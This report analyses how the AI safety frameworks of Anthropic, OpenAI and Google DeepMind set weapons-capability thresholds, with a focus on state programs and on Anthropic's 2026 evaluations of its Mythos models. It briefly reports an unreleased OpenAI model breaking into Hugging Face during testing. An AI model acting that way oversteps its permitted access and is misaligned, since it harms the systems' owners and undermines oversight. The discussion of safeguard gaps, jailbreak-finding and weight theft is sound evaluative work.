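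Anthropic's "well-resourced" team would fall below the top funding category in Zhang's taxonomy, which starts at $10 million. Aum Shinrikyo spent several times that amount on sarin alone.

The 1993 estimate is the only figure in the table close to Anthropic's, and it leaves out the research that a novel weapon requires. Anthropic's example makes sense if the model does most of that research. At $250,000 a year for each scientist's salary and supplies, $5 million would pay for five people for four years, which might be enough if the model did the work of dozens more.

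The budget of the team in the footnote would not cover a building. South Africa's chemical company, Delta G, spent roughly $50 million in today's money on land, buildings and equipment. The team needs a laboratory that somebody else has paid for, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the millions include one. The millions may cover only the running costs of a project inside an existing institute, like RAND's budgets for state hacking operations. In that case, the team could easily belong to a government, and its real resources would be far larger than its budget.

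A threshold based on a poorer team is harder for a model to reach, because the model has to make up for everything the team lacks before the team can succeed. Suppose a project has ten difficult parts, of which a state program can do nine and a team with $5 million can do six. A model that can do only the part the state program is missing would let the state finish the project but leave the small team with three parts undone. An evaluator who has the small team in mind would conclude that the model is below the threshold, even though it would enable a state program to succeed.

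Anthropic gives the team only as an example, so an evaluator can assume a better-funded one. The footnote about realistic threat actors supports this, if the evaluator considers the programs in North Korea and Russia realistic. But an example with a budget is likely to shape the tests more than a general instruction.

### Whether the line moved

In the policy's changelog, Anthropic wrote that the May change revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Opus 4.8, it called the change a clarification of what it had meant all along and listed it as one of two "minor updates". It believed that its earlier arguments that a model fell below the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

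In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi rejected the word "clarification" and called the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and another weakening of the policy. Many kinds of significant help could count under the February wording, but now only replacing leading specialists does, on the assumption that nothing else holds a program back. thezvi presumed that a well-funded state would have some chance of success with second-tier virologists, and doubted that a team needs to manage the whole project before a model becomes dangerous.

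*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the narrower objection that a model below the new threshold might still have reached the old one, so the new test does not show whether it did.

Anthropic's May threshold requires more help from the model than the February one but a less severe weapon, so it is not strictly harder to cross. A model that replaced a leading specialist in work on a weapon as bad as COVID-19, but no worse, would cross only the May threshold. A model that greatly sped up an expert team's work on something far worse, without replacing a specialist, would have crossed only the February one. Of the two changes, the increase in required help matters more for states.

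Some evidence supports Anthropic's account of its intentions. Three months before the change, its Risk Report had already compared AI's role to that of world-class experts, and the 2025 working definition had used a similar standard. The phrase "significantly help" was also too vague. Biologists in Anthropic's trial scored about twice as high with Opus 4.6 as without it. Many people would call that significant help, and a threshold that every useful research tool crosses would not distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones.

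Whether the old conclusions carry over depends on how Anthropic reached them. It had judged Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, to be below the February threshold because it was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and sorting good hypotheses from bad. A model with those weaknesses cannot replace a leading specialist either, so that reasoning still holds under the new wording. An argument that the resulting weapon would be no worse than COVID-19 would no longer hold.

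This also mostly answers the LessWrong objection for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview on most of Anthropic's biology tests, so it probably fell short of the old threshold as well. The exceptions were small or mixed. On one test it was slightly better at predicting how well RNA sequences would work (0.786 against 0.768) but much worse at ranking the best of them. The objection still applies to more capable models, because Anthropic has not promised to report whether they would have met the old wording.

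The best evidence for the critics is in the Opus 4.8 system card, where Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how far weapons development by actors "with existing expertise" might be accelerated. Under the February wording, a large enough acceleration could have counted as significant help to an expert-backed team. Since May it does not count, so Anthropic can confidently conclude that a model is below the threshold even while it is uncertain about the kind of help a state program is most likely to want.

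The Soviet Union's thousands of scientists did not field an engineered weapon, which counts against thezvi's presumption about second-tier staff. But secrecy and divided organization also held them back. Anthropic's definition is based on the assumption that scarce expertise is the main barrier, which may not always be true.

### Security as a recommendation

In February, Anthropic replaced the ASL-4 standards, which it had never described, with a two-part response to the novel-weapons threshold. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, covering the most likely routes to a novel weapon. It will also identify the most worrying routes and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them.

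The second part is advice to every developer, including Anthropic. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that its model will not make a catastrophe of this kind significantly more likely, whether people use the model or steal it. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly at RAND SL4. The exact level depends on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible system for enforcing the recommendations, so a state that joined such a system would no longer affect the level required.

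Anthropic does not promise SL4 unilaterally because it sees a collective action problem. If one company pauses to build stronger protections while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument has some merit for theft. A state that wants a model's help with biology can steal whichever model is easiest to steal, so SL4 at one company prevents little if another has an equally good model and weaker security. The argument fails when one developer is clearly ahead, because a thief could not get the same help elsewhere.

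Anthropic promises to delay development when it is clearly ahead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed only the novel-weapons threshold would not trigger the promise, even if Anthropic were far ahead of its competitors. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its own judgment.

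The policy's recommendations still mention states in the row for automated research. A developer at that level should protect against misuse and theft by users "backed by top-tier states", a phrase absent from the row for novel weapons. The two rows recommend roughly the same level of security, so the difference may be only in wording.

Reactions to the split differed. Williams and Freund thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow, but they feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In a personal post about version 3.0, an Anthropic employee expected some people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments and noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

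Anthropic's own plan therefore relies mostly on classifiers. Fable 5 is an example of the wider coverage, since it launched with nearly all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 the company cut those blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). However, Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its bioweapons classifiers had been off for contractors for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

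The plan does include one measure explicitly aimed at states. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program. It hoped this would help it stay ahead of "state-sponsored threat actors with large teams", according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company met the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties it had run from April to September. Matching several hundred freelancers is a good sign, but a state can assign a full-time team to finding jailbreaks.

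## The top tiers of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not mention states in their weapons thresholds either. OpenAI's highest biological tier describes help to "an expert", and Google DeepMind's describes help to "low to medium resourced actors". Google DeepMind mentions state attackers only when it discusses hacking, and OpenAI does not mention them at all.

### The versions in force

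The latest confirmed version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is version 2, from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributed the decision to two events. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and OpenAI had found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Neither event involved biology, so it is unclear whether the rewrite will change the weapons tiers.

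OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its Preparedness Framework by early December. On September 1, the company used the existing framework to conclude that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold, according to *Path to Astra*. At the end of that month, it was still working on a framework for safety during training, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a companion document that covers its legal duties, but the company still relies on the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

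Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, on April 17, 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest version in late September. In October, Google assessed its Gemini 4 Argon model against both weapons levels in that version, according to the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

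### OpenAI's expert

OpenAI has two tiers for biological and chemical weapons. The lower tier, High, concerns "novice" actors with a basic technical background who want to create known threats. A model reaches the upper tier, Critical, if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI's example is a threat comparable to a new agent in Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control's category for the most dangerous bioterrorism agents.

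A model can also reach Critical without an expert if, once a user connects it to tools and equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. This criterion does not refer to any actor, and it includes known agents if the law regulates them.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it leaves states out. At the High tier, it expects more frequent terrorism by "non-state actors". At the Critical tier, it is concerned about "proliferating" the ability to create a new threat that could kill millions of people, which suggests that it worries mainly about how many people could create one.

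OpenAI also tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the same actor could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. If a government could already make a weapon, a model's help is "net new" only if it lets the government make the weapon more cheaply or in larger quantities.

OpenAI does not specify how many experts a model has to enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises the same problem about the High tier, pointing out that the threshold might mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. For experts, this number matters most when they work together. If a model could enable one expert in fifty, a lone expert would have a 2% chance of success, while a team of 30, each working independently, would have about a 45% chance that at least one succeeded.

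OpenAI has no High or Critical tier for nuclear and radiological weapons. It moved them to a "research category" in 2025, arguing that the expertise needed is classified, that the physical barriers are significant, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Its concern there is a model that could enable or significantly accelerate the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". This is the closest OpenAI comes to describing a state program, since only states have built nuclear weapons. The description also includes acceleration, which is not part of the Critical tier for biology.

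If a model reaches Critical in biology, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical in any category. According to Constantin, the company paused work on it before giving it that rating. The cost of such a pause gives OpenAI a reason to read "enable an expert" narrowly.

### Google DeepMind's actors of low to medium resources

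Google DeepMind builds its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", each of which is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. The framework has only one such level for CBRN weapons. A model reaches it if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in certain "reference scenarios" that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company measures the uplift against a world without generative AI.

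Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its critical levels to single out the threats that need the strictest governance. In version 3.1 of its framework, the company later added a "tracked" level below the critical one, which concerns the same actors but significant instead of severe harm.

Google does not define "low to medium resourced", describe the reference scenarios or put a number on "severe". In its safety report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google referred only to "threat actors" when describing its search for such scenarios. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the update an improvement but objected that the framework still depends on internal judgment, with little outside accountability. That judgment is especially important for the weapons level because its terms are undefined.

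Google DeepMind does explain its choice of actor. In its security recommendation for the CBRN level, it wrote that low to medium resourced actors are likely to get the most uplift. The choice follows from how it defines its levels. If a threshold marks the minimum ability that could lead to severe harm, it depends on the weakest actor capable of such harm. By the time a model can help a strong state program, it has probably crossed the threshold already.

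The drawback is that nothing further happens when a model starts to help a state weapons program. OpenAI and Anthropic each have an upper tier that could cover that change, but Google DeepMind's highest CBRN level is closer to the lower tiers of the other two.

### Where states appear

For the CBRN level, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It acknowledges that theft could be highly damaging because defenses against some of these weapons are hard to build, but argues that the actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it, even at the level of RAND's OC3, the category for crime syndicates and insiders.

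The company says in explaining its threshold for cyberattacks that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that greatly helps with such attacks. It still recommends the same Security Level 2+, because it expects that automated defenses and social adaptation would limit the damage from a theft and that stronger security would slow innovation.

Google DeepMind's security tests may still cover attacks by state hackers. One additional measure it gives as an example is a simulated attack by an "Advanced Persistent Threat" group, the industry's term for skilled hackers who stay inside a network for a long time, many of whom work for governments. The company also recommends security aligned with RAND's SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. SL4 is meant to defend against state hackers, but the recommendation does not mention states.

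OpenAI does not use RAND's levels. It requires layered security for High models against "external and internal adversaries" and gives professional hackers and terrorists as examples of malicious users. Its Critical cyber threshold depends on what a model can do without human help, so the attacker's identity does not matter. OpenAI says such a model could let "unilateral actors" hack military or industrial systems. The term "unilateral actors" could include a state.

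### One ministry laboratory under three frameworks

To see how these wordings differ, suppose a government ministry runs a laboratory with 30 PhD scientists, $5 million a year, working containment facilities and no world-leading specialist in designing pathogens. It has about as many technical staff as South Africa's Roodeplaat laboratory had, with better qualifications but less than half the yearly budget. That is about $167,000 per scientist, so the ministry probably pays for the building separately.

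Whether a threshold registers help to this laboratory depends on what the model does for it.

| What the model does | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the time needed to make a known agent | No | Yes, if the laboratory is "medium resourced" and the harm severe | No |
| Halves the time needed for a novel agent that the laboratory would have developed anyway | Doubtful | Yes, on the same conditions | No |
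| Supplies expertise without which the laboratory could not develop a novel agent | Critical | Yes, on the same conditions | CB-2, if the damage would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Makes a regulated, known agent with the laboratory's equipment and no human help | Critical | Yes, on the same conditions | Not under CB-2; CB-1 if people with basic backgrounds could also use it |

Under OpenAI's framework, the budget and the ministry are irrelevant. Any of the 30 scientists could plausibly count as an expert, and a model that enabled one of them to develop a dangerous novel agent would reach the Critical tier. Help with a known agent would not count at the High tier because the scientists are not novices. Speeding up the laboratory's work may not count either, because a model that saves time does not clearly "enable" something the laboratory would have done anyway.

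Anthropic's current wording fits the laboratory best. The laboratory matches the company's example of a well-resourced team, assuming its scientists trained at good universities. But the model's help would count only if it replaced a leading specialist whom the ministry could not otherwise recruit.

Google DeepMind's wording covers the broadest range of help but is the least clear about who receives it. It includes help with known and novel agents, and it could include acceleration, since finishing a weapon sooner can add expected harm. Suppose a model lets a laboratory finish a weapon four years earlier, the weapon has a 0.1% chance of release each year, and a release would kill a million people. The four extra years add 4,000 expected deaths. Google DeepMind could count that as expected harm "at severe scale", a phrase it does not define.

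But the laboratory may not have "low to medium" resources. Its budget is far smaller than the Soviet program's but far larger than that of most terrorist plots. On RAND's scale for hacking operations, its staff and yearly budget would put it between a crime syndicate (OC3) and a standard operation by a leading state (OC4). An evaluator could reasonably place it inside or outside the "low to medium" category.

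If the ministry doubled the laboratory's budget every few years, Google DeepMind's threshold would eventually stop covering it, even as the laboratory became more dangerous. OpenAI's threshold would still cover it, because the laboratory's scientists would still be experts. Anthropic's would cover the team but become harder to meet, since a richer laboratory is more likely to have its own leading specialist.

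These results concern help to this one laboratory. A model that can halve the time the laboratory needs for a known agent may also be able to guide a novice, which would put it over the lower tier at OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap matters most for a model that is useful only to people who already have training and equipment.

The companies' responses differ even more than their thresholds. If a model gave the laboratory the missing expertise for a novel agent, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would commit to at least its ASL-3 protections and recommend that the whole industry adopt security at roughly RAND SL4. Google DeepMind would recommend Security Level 2+ and require a safety case before releasing the model. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The responses differ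 partly because a model would probably reach Google DeepMind's threshold earlier.

### Naming skill or resources in place of a state

The main advantage of defining a threshold by skill is that a developer can recruit people with that skill and test them, as it could under Anthropic's old working definition of CBRN-4. Skill and money are also easier to judge than a government's intentions. Anthropic could not establish whether any of the scientists it found using Claude for worrying biology worked for a weapons program, which an evaluator applying OpenAI's wording would not need to know.

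A threshold that does not mention states covers private groups like Aum Shinrikyo and avoids accusing any particular government on the basis of secret evidence.

However, a laboratory's capabilities depend on more than skill. OpenAI's "expert" might be a retired professor working alone at home or one of the ministry's 30 scientists, who can test the model's suggestions and ask colleagues about them.

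Resources alone are an equally incomplete measure. A sect with $5 million a year and no biologists has the same budget as the ministry's laboratory but needs a much more capable model. Google DeepMind's wording covers both, and the reference scenarios presumably distinguish them.

The largest problem is theft. Google DeepMind's argument for Security Level 2+ assumes that the actor who benefits from the model would also have to steal it. The ministry's scientists may know nothing about hacking, but their government may have an intelligence service that can steal the model for them. If the laboratory counts as "medium resourced", the threshold covers it, but the recommended security does not protect against it.

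OpenAI's wording does not create this contradiction, because OpenAI has not yet described the security its Critical tier for biology would require. When it does, it will have to decide whether its "expert" might have government backing.

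## The 2026 judgments on the Claude Mythos models

Claude Mythos is Anthropic's most capable class of model. Between April and September 2026, the company tested three Mythos models against CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It concluded each time that the model did not reach the threshold, though its reasoning changed. By June, Anthropic thought its strongest model could significantly help a well-resourced team but still judged it to be below the threshold.

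Since June, Anthropic has released each of these models in two forms that share the same weights. Fable is for the public and has extra filters on biology and hacking. Mythos has looser filters, and only organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use it.

### Mythos Preview and the literal reading

In April the February wording of CB-2 was still in force, and it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview acknowledges that, under a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already met that wording, because they make such teams more productive in general.

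Anthropic did not consider this the danger it had in mind. It wanted the threshold to mark a "major step-change", such as having a world-leading expert always available. It compared this aim with its 2025 working definition of CBRN-4 and said it would probably revise the policy, which it did seven weeks later. This supports its claim that the May rewording expressed an existing intention, although Anthropic first published that intention alongside a model that met the literal text.

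In the human tests, PhD biologists with no background in weapons or defense had up to 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophic attack on paper. Outside graders judged none of the ten plans both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and thought the results were similar to those from earlier models. But specialists in biodefense and virology consistently reached scenarios they judged largely feasible. Anthropic concluded the model was a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities".

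That is more reassuring about newcomers than about state programs, which have specialists. The specialists had no control group, so the exercise could not show how feasible their plans would have been without the model. Their ratings suggest moderate help. On Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, the biologists' median rating was 2, for meaningful time saved. Two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

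Mythos Preview also attempted the virology protocol trial without human help. Its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used it. The biologists therefore added little to what the model could do alone, though a plan with four critical failures would not work unless someone corrected it.

Anthropic judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel weapons would have stayed low even if it had released Mythos Preview to everyone. It withheld the model because of its hacking ability. It acknowledged that its conclusions increasingly rested on subjective judgments, because the model had reached the top of many objectively scored tests.

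### Mythos 5 and the rice experiment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appeared on June 9, two weeks after the new wording took effect. Under that wording, CB-2 applied to a model if a well-resourced team using it could do what would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist.

The most direct test of that question used a defensive problem. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

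Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence in favor of CB-2. But every team had the model, so the exercise could not show how far behind the generalists would have been without it. With only six teams, generalists would also have taken the top two places one time in five by chance. The result is consistent with the model having erased the specialists' advantage, but also with a modest remaining advantage that chance hid.

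Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The model made the work about 36 times faster if the graders meant days for a team of two, or about 18 times faster if they meant one person's days. Both figures cover only planning, because the teams did not grow any rice.

Chemistry experts also rated the model at or near the level of a knowledgeable specialist, a higher rating than the typical biologist gave it. Several experts in both fields said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. On a new test, Mythos 5 predicted which altered versions of a harmless gene-therapy virus would assemble correctly. Earlier models did worse when Anthropic gave them potentially misleading data to learn from, but Mythos 5 did not, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgment.

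The evidence against came mainly from open-ended work. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, planned catastrophic scenarios with the model, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that Mythos 5 recombined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones, and that it preferred elaborate designs to simple ones. It also tended to accept any premise a user supplied, and sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan but went ahead with it anyway.

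Anthropic considered poor original ideas and poor strategic judgment the most disqualifying of these weaknesses. It added that AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best out of a model takes expertise in both science and language models. The need for expertise is less reassuring in the case of a state, which can hire both kinds of expert and give them years to practice.

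### How a model can give significant uplift and stay below CB-2

In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, though this was a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. It also concluded that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on a novel biological weapon and materially improve their chances of success.

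The two statements are compatible because a model can provide uplift without matching the contribution of a leading specialist, which is the threshold CB-2 sets. Suppose a team of competent biologists has a 5% chance of developing a novel weapon, and recruiting such a specialist would raise that to 40%. A model that raises it to 15% triples the team's chances but helps much less than the specialist would. A later model could raise it to 30%, six times the original chance, and still fall below the threshold.

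The definition also requires the team to get from design to deployment. Anthropic wrote that substitution for world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas", which it did not identify, and did not consider this enough to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. But a program that lacks only a specialist in one of those areas could get the missing expertise from the model. Whether Mythos 5 crosses CB-2 therefore depends partly on which team the evaluator has in mind.

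Under the earlier wordings, the answer could easily have been different. Read plainly, Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 meets the main clause of CBRN-4, which covered speeding up a state program's work. The February wording would probably have covered the model too, if the weapon were far worse than COVID-19. In April Anthropic had rejected the literal reading, arguing that it caught only general productivity, but its June statement was about weapons development itself. Anthropic could still reply that it always meant something closer to a world-class team, and by that standard the weaknesses in its tests count against the model having crossed the threshold.

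### What a state could steal

Anthropic wrote in June that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a "significant chance" of using Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights.

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security for Mythos 5. It had left most state attackers out of that standard because they would gain little from the model, a reason that is hard to reconcile with its own assessment of Mythos 5. Security at roughly RAND SL4 is recommended only once a model reaches CB-2, so the recommendation did not apply to Mythos 5, which was judged to fall short of that threshold.

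Anthropic gave three reasons for accepting the risk for the time being. It did not think such states were prioritizing stealing the model, it did not think the risk of such access was higher than for other models on the market, and it was working on stronger protections. The first reason depends on intelligence that outsiders cannot check and that could change quickly. The second is weakest for the company with the leading model.

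### The August Risk Report

On August 14, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which covers all its models together. According to The Next Web, the company wrote that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the reworded threshold for novel weapons. The brokerage site Webull reported that Anthropic rated the risk from such weapons as low but stressed substantial uncertainty.

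Anthropic had used almost the same words in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable model it assessed. Between the two statements, it wrote that Mythos 5 posed a higher risk in this category than any previous model. The rating stayed at "low" throughout, so it was too coarse to show that increase.

The report covers the period up to July 15 and includes an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. The company described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not run its full set of pre-release tests on it. Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers, but it doesn't give a state less reason to steal the weights.

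The report also gave details of the eleven months in which Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' platforms. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. Anthropic wrote that many vendors lacked screening that could stop "even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with basic technical backgrounds. A state could presumably also have placed someone among the people with access, far more easily than it could have broken into Anthropic's systems.

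Nothing suggests that one did. Anthropic had a model search every message from the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. Most came from Anthropic staff or authorized safety testing. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations on potentially dual-use subjects. In a separate incident, a few contractors used a stolen access key. For about two weeks, that key could reach Mythos Preview with no biology classifiers running. Anthropic blocked this access the day it found out.

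The failures mostly concern access to help with known weapons, but they also affect the judgment on novel weapons, because Anthropic's case for tolerating a model just below CB-2 relies on its classifiers and access controls. The company said discovering them made it more likely that similar gaps existed elsewhere.

### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reported modest gains over Mythos 5 and the same conclusion on CB-2. The table compares the main results. In the RNA test, Dyno Therapeutics compared models with people in the job market.

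| | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratings from biologists, 0 to 4 | Median 2; two experts gave 3 | Two experts rated it at or above a knowledgeable specialist | Median 2 |
| Uplift ratings from chemists | No scores published | At or near 3 | 3, 3 and 0 |
| Rice exercise | Not run | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team | Specialists slightly ahead |
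| RNA prediction, average | Above 90% of people | Above 90% of people | Above 90% of people |
| RNA design, average | Above 75% of people | Above 75% of people | Above 75% of people |
| Best single RNA attempt | Below the best person | Above the best person on design | Above the best person on prediction |
| Judgment on CB-2 | Below | Below, but much less clearly | Below, with some uncertainty |

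Anthropic repeated the rice exercise with five biologists, two of them specialists. The specialists did slightly better this time, partly because they noticed small technical problems that the model missed. But the graders could not reliably tell who had written which plan, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Judging by both rounds, Mythos models probably close most of the gap between a general biologist and a specialist on a written plan.

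The red-teamers did not see a corresponding improvement, and biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 the same as Mythos 5 or lower. Anthropic listed two further weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. The model almost never invented citations anymore, but it sometimes misstated what real papers had found, an error that only someone who knows the field would catch. It also produced laboratory plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff.

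These weaknesses matter less to an established program, which has people who know the literature and may have the space and staff that the model wrongly assumed were available. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. The lack of new ideas is a more serious limit for a program, because its experts want ideas they cannot think of themselves. Both specialists and generalists told Anthropic that the model did not supply ideas they lacked.

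The conclusion depends on the model's weaknesses, and the testing may have exaggerated them. The red-teamers mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its trained refusals, and Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse. Anthropic still considers the results relevant because it sees similar weaknesses in the finished model, but it said the problem modestly reduced its confidence.

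Mythos 5.2 followed in November. The safety results are in a separate system card, but Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives some indication of the change in ability. On a test that gives models 24 hours to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5, from the class below, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Protein design is one part of biological research, and these scores are weak evidence about strategic judgment, which Anthropic had treated as the larger obstacle. But the Opus score matters for Mythos's safeguards, because they hand sensitive questions to an Opus model.

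### Biology filters without a crossed threshold

Anthropic put Fable 5's broad biology filters in place in June, although it had judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2. In the company's own apps, a filtered question goes automatically to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. Programs that call Fable 5 directly receive a refusal unless their developers have set up a substitute.

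The filters inconvenienced ordinary users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi described the range of affected questions as "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic, which had expected complaints, argued that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the filters by rewriting the rules the classifier learns from, asking outside experts to comment on them, and retraining the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly go through, and doctors can get more help. Requests about molecular design, virology and toxicology still go to Opus, so professional biologists cannot use Fable 5 for much of their work.

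The narrowing probably weakens protection against state programs only slightly. Their scientists do not need Fable 5 to interpret a blood test, and the subjects they would want help with are still blocked. The remaining risk comes from jailbreaks and from questions that fall between clearly harmless and dual-use, where the new classifier has to make finer distinctions than the old one did.

Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic checks who researchers are and gives those it approves versions of the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology filters. It keeps data from Mythos use for 30 days by default to look for misuse, though it is building a system that would do this monitoring on storage the customer controls. Access to Mythos 5 stopped for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organizations after the US government lifted export controls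 on the model. Export controls are one of the few measures meant to limit which countries can use a model.

The only misuse of a Fable or Mythos model that Anthropic reported in September was a case of distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation can bypass the filters because a rival's copy would have whatever safeguards the rival chose. Fable 5 also has classifiers against distillation.

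### Few experts, few automatic tests

Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 assessment agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but objected to how little evidence supported that conclusion. The human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three of them judged the model on chemical weapons. One gave a 0, meaning the model was no better than a textbook or a simple web search, and the other two gave a 3. That spread reflects the experts, or how they used the model, as much as the model itself.

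The small numbers also affect the warning level Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, which required at least three ratings of 4, the highest rating. The panel had only three chemists, so all of them would have to give a 4, and the chemistry results alone could hardly ever trigger the warning.

The reviewers' second objection concerned automatic tests, which a developer can repeat quickly for every new model. Anthropic used the same two tests, the RNA test and the gene-therapy virus test, for CB-2 on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both cover predicting or designing sequences, a narrow part of developing a weapon, and Anthropic calls them necessary but insufficient. As models improve faster, tests that need weeks of experts' time may become too slow. The reviewers wanted automatic tests aimed at the particular steps that hold weapons programs back.

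They were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. It had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other dangers, such as automated AI research. Independent experts graded the rice exercise, but that is different from checking the whole argument against unpublished data. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the Risk Reports but had not done so for the August one. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should request one for at least the next report.

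Anthropic has conceded part of this criticism in its documents, accepting that short tests may miss gains in real research, that it cannot check in a laboratory whether the designs would work, and that it must fix the problem with the version it gave to red-teamers. These concessions do not address the call for an outside assessor, who would be most useful where the evidence is opinion.

### The missing levels in between

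Another critic used the Mythos 5 decision to argue that the design of thresholds like CB-2 favors the answer "not crossed". To conclude that a model has crossed such a threshold, a company needs evidence about the whole path from design to deployment, which it cannot ethically test, but it can conclude the opposite by finding just one weak or uncertain step. This can happen even when the company acts in complete good faith. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 were a sensible response to the evidence, but no published rule required them.

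The critic proposed keeping the upper thresholds and adding warning levels below them, based on results a company can measure, such as how long a task takes or how much an expert has to correct. The company would decide in advance which safeguards each level triggers. For example, if Anthropic had promised to add biology filters once teams could do a month's planning in two days, Mythos 5's results in the rice exercise would have triggered them by a wide margin.

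thezvi described the same gap from the other direction. After reading the August report, thezvi expected Anthropic to act as if a model had crossed when it was obviously risky, and to change the threshold or find some way around it when a crossing seemed harmless. On this view the company takes its thresholds seriously but not literally. The Mythos 5 decision fits the first half of that description. Its weakness is that outsiders cannot predict what the company will do, or hold it to anything if it decides differently next time.

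Intermediate levels also pose a problem, because any test that detects real help to biologists will also detect an excellent research tool. Every new model would trigger a level set too low, as it would have under a literal reading of the February wording. Anthropic already publishes several intermediate levels, which it calls "benchmarks of notable capability". Every Mythos model from April to September passed the first of them on the RNA test, but Anthropic has not said which safeguard, if any, passing it should require.
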